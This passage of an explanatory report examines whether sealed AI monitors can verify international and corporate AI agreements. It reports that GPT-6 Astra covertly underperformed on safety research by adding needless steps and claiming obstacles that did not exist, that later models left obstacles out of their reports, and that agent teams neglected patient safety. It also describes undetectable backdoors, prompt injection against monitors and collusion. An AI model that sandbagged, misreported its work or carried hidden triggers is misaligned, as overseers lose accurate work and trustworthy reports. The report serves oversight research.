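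Attestation could also fail without anyone touching the hardware, because it relies on digital signatures. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. However, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

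The weaknesses have no known effect on attestation. If they did affect the signatures that a TEE uses, an attacker might be able to forge the TEE's statements from anywhere. Cankaya's taps also sign their hashes, but a forged signature would do less damage there because both states keep their own copies of the hashes as they arrive. A weakness in the hash function would be more serious, since the watched state might then be able to replace an incriminating record with an innocent one that has the same hash. Using the post-quantum standards from the start would be sensible for any new verification system.

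The two sides of this disagreement hold fairly similar views in practice. Gloria Z considers today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) too vulnerable to use in a treaty but thinks the flaws are fixable, especially if manufacturers publish their chip designs. Cankaya is sceptical about publishing designs, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. For now, TEEs seem useful as one safeguard among several, but a state shouldn't rely on them alone for its security.

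In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. TEEs and network taps can each produce commitments to what a computer did. If states used both, a cheat would have to defeat two systems that depend on different hardware. In either case, the checking would take place in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. This would keep the checking away from the watched state's engineers, but that state's secret data would have to leave its facilities, which Cankaya's design tries to avoid.

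### What states could verify today

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Equipment outside the AI chips, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work to design and install, although they acknowledge many open questions about cost and difficulty. New security features inside the chips would take years. They consider verification of AI in weapons very limited today and expect it to remain limited after five years of serious effort. States could already verify some simpler agreements, such as one to pool resources for a joint AI project.

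Human inspectors could do some of the work in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. They also suggest limiting the speed of the cables that connect groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors could check such a limit without reading any code or using an AI monitor. States that want an agreement soon would therefore do better to start with rules about chips and cables than with rules about what the chips are used for.

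None of this equipment can reveal a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Distributed training makes the problem worse, because developers can train one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes alongside technical measures such as network taps and rerunning selected work. States can also look for undeclared sites with satellites and spies, as they did during the Cold War.

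## Whether the AI monitor deserves the trust of the parties and of outsiders

Even if the hardware keeps every secret and nobody can forge an attestation, the two parties still have to decide whether to believe the model that judged the evidence. They know only exactly which model it was. Outsiders face a further risk, because a monitor that serves both parties faithfully can also help them harm everyone else. Hardly anyone has studied these problems in a working monitor. Most of the evidence comes from research on other uses of AI, and applying it to monitors takes some guesswork.

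### Whose model it is

Attestation favours open-weight models, and choosing one no longer means accepting a much weaker monitor. For each open-weight model, the researcher Sebastian Raschka has measured how long before the release of its weights a closed model had reached the same score on a fixed index. This lag is usually two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi led the open-weight models with 337 points, while the best closed model had 368.

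Running such a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla. NVIDIA says its confidential computing can cover at most eight processors. Parties with less equipment would have to accept a larger drop in ability. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below it.

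For an American regulator, a model's country of origin may be a bigger obstacle to trust than hardware. In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models alarming, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They compared it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to install and very expensive to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

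A sealed monitor avoids some of these dangers. It can't send data to China if the environment releases only one word, and the parties can replace it when they next renew the plan. But a TEE wouldn't stop a model from passing every ordinary evaluation and then giving wrong verdicts about certain companies, which would still be a serious problem.

The regulator could choose a different model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counted six laboratories in three countries with competitive open-weight models in June 2026, including Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. But a Chinese company might object to an American monitor for the same reasons an American regulator objects to a Chinese one.

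An open-weight release usually contains the model's finished parameters but not the training data or the code that produced them. The parties therefore learn very little about where the parameters came from, and they cannot settle whether to trust the monitor by inspecting the model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with a full account of the training data. Fully open models such as OLMo, from the research institute AI2, include the data and the training code.

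### Backdoors that testing can't find

A developer could train a model to behave well except when it sees a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues considered a company that trains a classifier for a customer and wants to be able to change the classifier's answers later. They proved that some backdoors of this kind are practically impossible to find.

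Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, the same tool a chip uses to sign an attestation. The company starts with an honest classifier, *h*. It adds a check that reads one part of every input *x* as a message and another part as a signature. The finished classifier, *h*′, works as follows:

*h*′(*x*) = the opposite of *h*(*x*) if the signature is valid, and *h*(*x*) otherwise.

Anyone who holds the secret key can reverse the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input so that it carries a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which *h*′ and *h* differ would require forging a signature. A customer could therefore test the classifier on a billion inputs and learn nothing about the backdoor.

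A customer who had the parameters might notice the signature check, because classifiers don't normally contain one. In the other construction, the company uses a standard training method and genuine data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Even a customer with all the parameters and the training data could then find the backdoor only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

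That second proof covers only simple models with one layer of random features. A large language model has many layers, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor in one from an expert who has its parameters. It also isn't evidence that Moonshot or any other developer has tried to hide one. The result does mean that a perfect test record can't rule out a backdoor, and the parties shouldn't assume they would find one just because they can download the model.

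A backdoor in a monitor is useful only to someone who can put its trigger in the evidence, and the watched party supplies the evidence. The danger is therefore greatest when the watched party has ties to the model's developer, as when a Chinese model checks a Chinese data centre. A model built by the relying party's allies is much less likely to contain a backdoor that helps the watched party. It could still leak information by raising a false alarm as a coded message, but restricting it to one-word answers limits how much it could reveal.

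It would make sense to let the party relying on the monitor choose the model, and let the party being watched limit what it can report. In an agreement between two states, each could choose the model that inspects the other.

The parties could also try to break the trigger without knowing what it is. A signature is valid only if every bit arrives unchanged, so a program could reformat the code and reword the comments before the monitor reads them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a similar defence, which adds random noise to each input. Rewording could destroy evidence, though, and it might not stop a trigger that depends on the meaning of a passage rather than its exact characters.

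Most monitored parties would find prompt injection much easier than planting a backdoor, because they can practise on their own copy of an open-weight monitor and need no help from its developer.

### A monitor that quietly does less

Even a model with no backdoor may do less work than it appears to. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this when helping with AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account at length. Researchers had noticed Astra adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

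OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

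Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra refused, and 4.7 points when OpenAI also left out runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore often have seen a passing doubt, but no decision to do less.

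OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming as part of a strategy. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, since safety research often involves work that looks harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Both points seem right, but the motive matters little to a party that relies on the monitor and receives only its verdict.

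No experiment has measured whether this happens in audits, so applying it to monitors is an inference, but the resemblance is close enough to worry about. A monitor looking for plans to make nerve agents has to read a lot about nerve agents, and one that checks an AI developer has to read about attacks and attempts to evade oversight. If either monitor stopped after a third of the files without reporting it, it would return the same "no violation" as a monitor that had read them all. For example, a monitor that would normally find 80 of 100 planted violations would find only 50 if its performance fell in the same proportion as Astra's.

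The wording of the plan could make this worse. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, and two nervous parties might well include such an instruction. Before signing, they could use OpenAI's method to test the wording by running the monitor on the same planted violations under several descriptions of the task, then choose the description under which it found the most.

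They could also have the environment report how many files the monitor opened. A number between 1 and 1,000 adds only about 10 bits to the leakage bound. The count would reveal that a monitor had opened only 12 of 900 files, but not that it had opened every file and paid little attention.

Tests before use can only partly establish whether a monitor deserves trust. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Sealing a monitor largely rules out observation in real use, because almost no one can see its work. Fixed tests are also limited because a model may recognise them. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests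 still tended to do better in use. Test scores may therefore be more useful for choosing between two monitors than for predicting how often the chosen one will be wrong.

The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. All these models are closed. An open-weight monitor may behave differently, but the parties would have to test that.

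### Agents that check less in a team

Auditing a company's whole codebase may take several agents, because it is a lot for one to read. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

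The agents could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams of one manager and eight programmers gave much more priority to saving money than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

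The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of its copies would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted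 for part of the gap with only one model.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

These teams were building software, not auditing it, and all of them ran on Claude models. Another Claude model classified their behaviour, knowing how each run had turned out. Still, an audit could fail in the same way. One agent might check the sign-up page and another the error log, and each might find its own part in order, but neither would check whether a password entered on the page ends up in the log.

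The agents in the experiment often missed problems because they stuck to their assigned tasks, so making one agent responsible for the whole verdict would probably help. This conflicts somewhat with the plan, though, because a watched party wants a monitor that sticks to its task. A reasonable compromise is to let the lead agent read anything the plan covers but tightly limit what it can report.

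### Five monitors and a majority vote

If one model might be faulty, the parties could ask several. The panel of five models from five countries, suggested for customer monitoring as a defence against coded messages, could also outvote a model that makes a mistake. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are wrong about the same case is

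10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%.

If five monitors each err 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time, which is about 43 times less often than a single monitor. This benefit depends heavily on independence. If 2% of cases mislead all five monitors, and the monitors err independently on the rest, with each still wrong 5% of the time overall, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, because voting removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones.

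| Panel | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| One monitor, wrong 5% of the time | 5% |
| Three independent monitors, each wrong 5% of the time | 0.73% |
| The same three plus two that are wrong 20% of the time | 0.81% |
| Five independent monitors, each wrong 5% of the time | 0.12% |
| Five monitors, each wrong 5% of the time, that all fail on the same 2% of cases | 2.0% |

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and random mistakes, they would do so a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this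 Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. It also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

These results come from general test questions, not audits, so the parties can't use them to work out which row of the table applies to them. But the results suggest that the 0.12% is far too optimistic.

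Choosing models from different countries may help less than it seems to. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes in its report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a Chinese monitor may have learned some of its mistakes from an American one. Five countries may also be too many. AI Central found competitive open-weight models in only three countries, and the table shows that adding two weak monitors to three good ones can make the majority slightly less reliable.

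The parties could estimate for themselves how much the monitors' misses overlap by giving all five the same hundred planted violations. If each monitor misses five and they are the same five, a vote will not catch them. The parties should also run the monitors separately and not tell them about the vote. Srinivasan and colleagues did not study voting, but a model told that four others are checking the same files might check them less carefully.

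Instead of requiring a majority, the panel could start an investigation whenever any one monitor flags a case. It would then miss only the violations that all five monitors missed. But if each monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent cases, independently of the others, about 23% of innocent cases would lead to an investigation. That rate may be acceptable for a yearly audit, but not for a scan of a million conversations.

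### When both parties benefit and others pay

The safeguards described so far protect the two signatories from each other but don't protect anyone else. Forethought worries that confidential coordination could help colluding companies, crime rings and people plotting a coup. Small groups with a clear common interest already find it easier to organise than the public does, and secrecy would add to that advantage.

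A US legal case shows how companies can coordinate without seeing each other's data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend prices to each of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

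RealPage's software played a role similar to that of a trusted third party, though it is not an AI monitor in a TEE. Landlords could benefit from rivals' leases without seeing them. A strict leakage bound would not have helped tenants, because a recommended rent between $1,000 and $3,000, in whole dollars, carries only about 11 bits, and those bits are enough to set what a tenant has to pay every month.

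In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. Under its terms, RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. The company could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt. A federal judge must find it to be in the public interest before it becomes a binding judgment. In a separate lawsuit by renters, Greystar, the largest US landlord, and 25 other companies agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million.

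The settlement restricts the age and use of the data and the level of detail in the results. A plan for an AI monitor specifies much the same things, so a competition authority could review it before it took effect. The review would have to be mandatory, because two companies that intend to collude will sign a plan that lets them. Publishing the plan, or at least the questions in it, would also let customers and journalists object. Companies fixing prices would lose a lot from publication, but AI companies checking whether a rival has paused training would lose fairly little.

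Forethought still favours developing some versions of this technology. It argues that the benefits are very large, that somebody will probably build it anyway, and that people could also use it to coordinate against the abuses. But it calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

One of Forethought's proposals is for an AI system to monitor institutions on the public's behalf, comparing their public statements with their internal records and reporting contradictions to an oversight body. Its example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of a faulty computer system while the public had little means of checking the Post Office's claims. A false positive could unfairly damage an institution's reputation, so Forethought suggests giving institutions a right to submit further evidence. Such a system would probably need new laws, since an institution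 with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

### A planned test

Few of the prototypes have faced opponents with a real incentive to break them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Rowstron developed Agentic Witnessing, plans to provide such opponents. *Scaling Trust* describes ARIA's programme, which has nearly £50 million to develop ways for AI agents to negotiate, trade and verify each other's claims securely. The programme centres on the Arena, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The prizes total several million pounds.

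The Arena is due to open in early 2027. An earlier call for partners, archived on the funding page of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, gave the opening date as the third quarter of 2026. ARIA has published an initial specification and is building the site with three partners, including Amodo Design, which ran the early memory-wiping experiments.

The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), explains the scoring. Each agent receives a task and a set of security rules, such as a ban on revealing certain data. One score measures how well the agent completes the task, and another measures how well it follows the rules. Attacking teams earn points only by making other agents break their rules. ARIA will enter its own basic agent and attackers for comparison, and plans to publish results after 60 days by default.

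This should produce much better evidence about leaks than a demonstration where nobody tries to cheat. It may produce less evidence about whether a monitor's verdicts are right. ARIA expects to focus on tools for negotiation and for designing secure protocols, and it believes that work on coordination can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is plausible for secrecy, because a filter can stop a bad agent from revealing a secret, but much less plausible for accurate monitoring, because no filter can make a careless agent read the files properly.

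The two main scores also don't measure effects on anyone who isn't competing. Agents that secretly agreed to raise their prices could complete their tasks, leak nothing and score well on both. ARIA lists among its open concerns the possibility that agents will form cartels against humans. Since the Arena's agents will sell real products, the organisers could look for such collusion by checking whether prices rise when the agents can negotiate in private.
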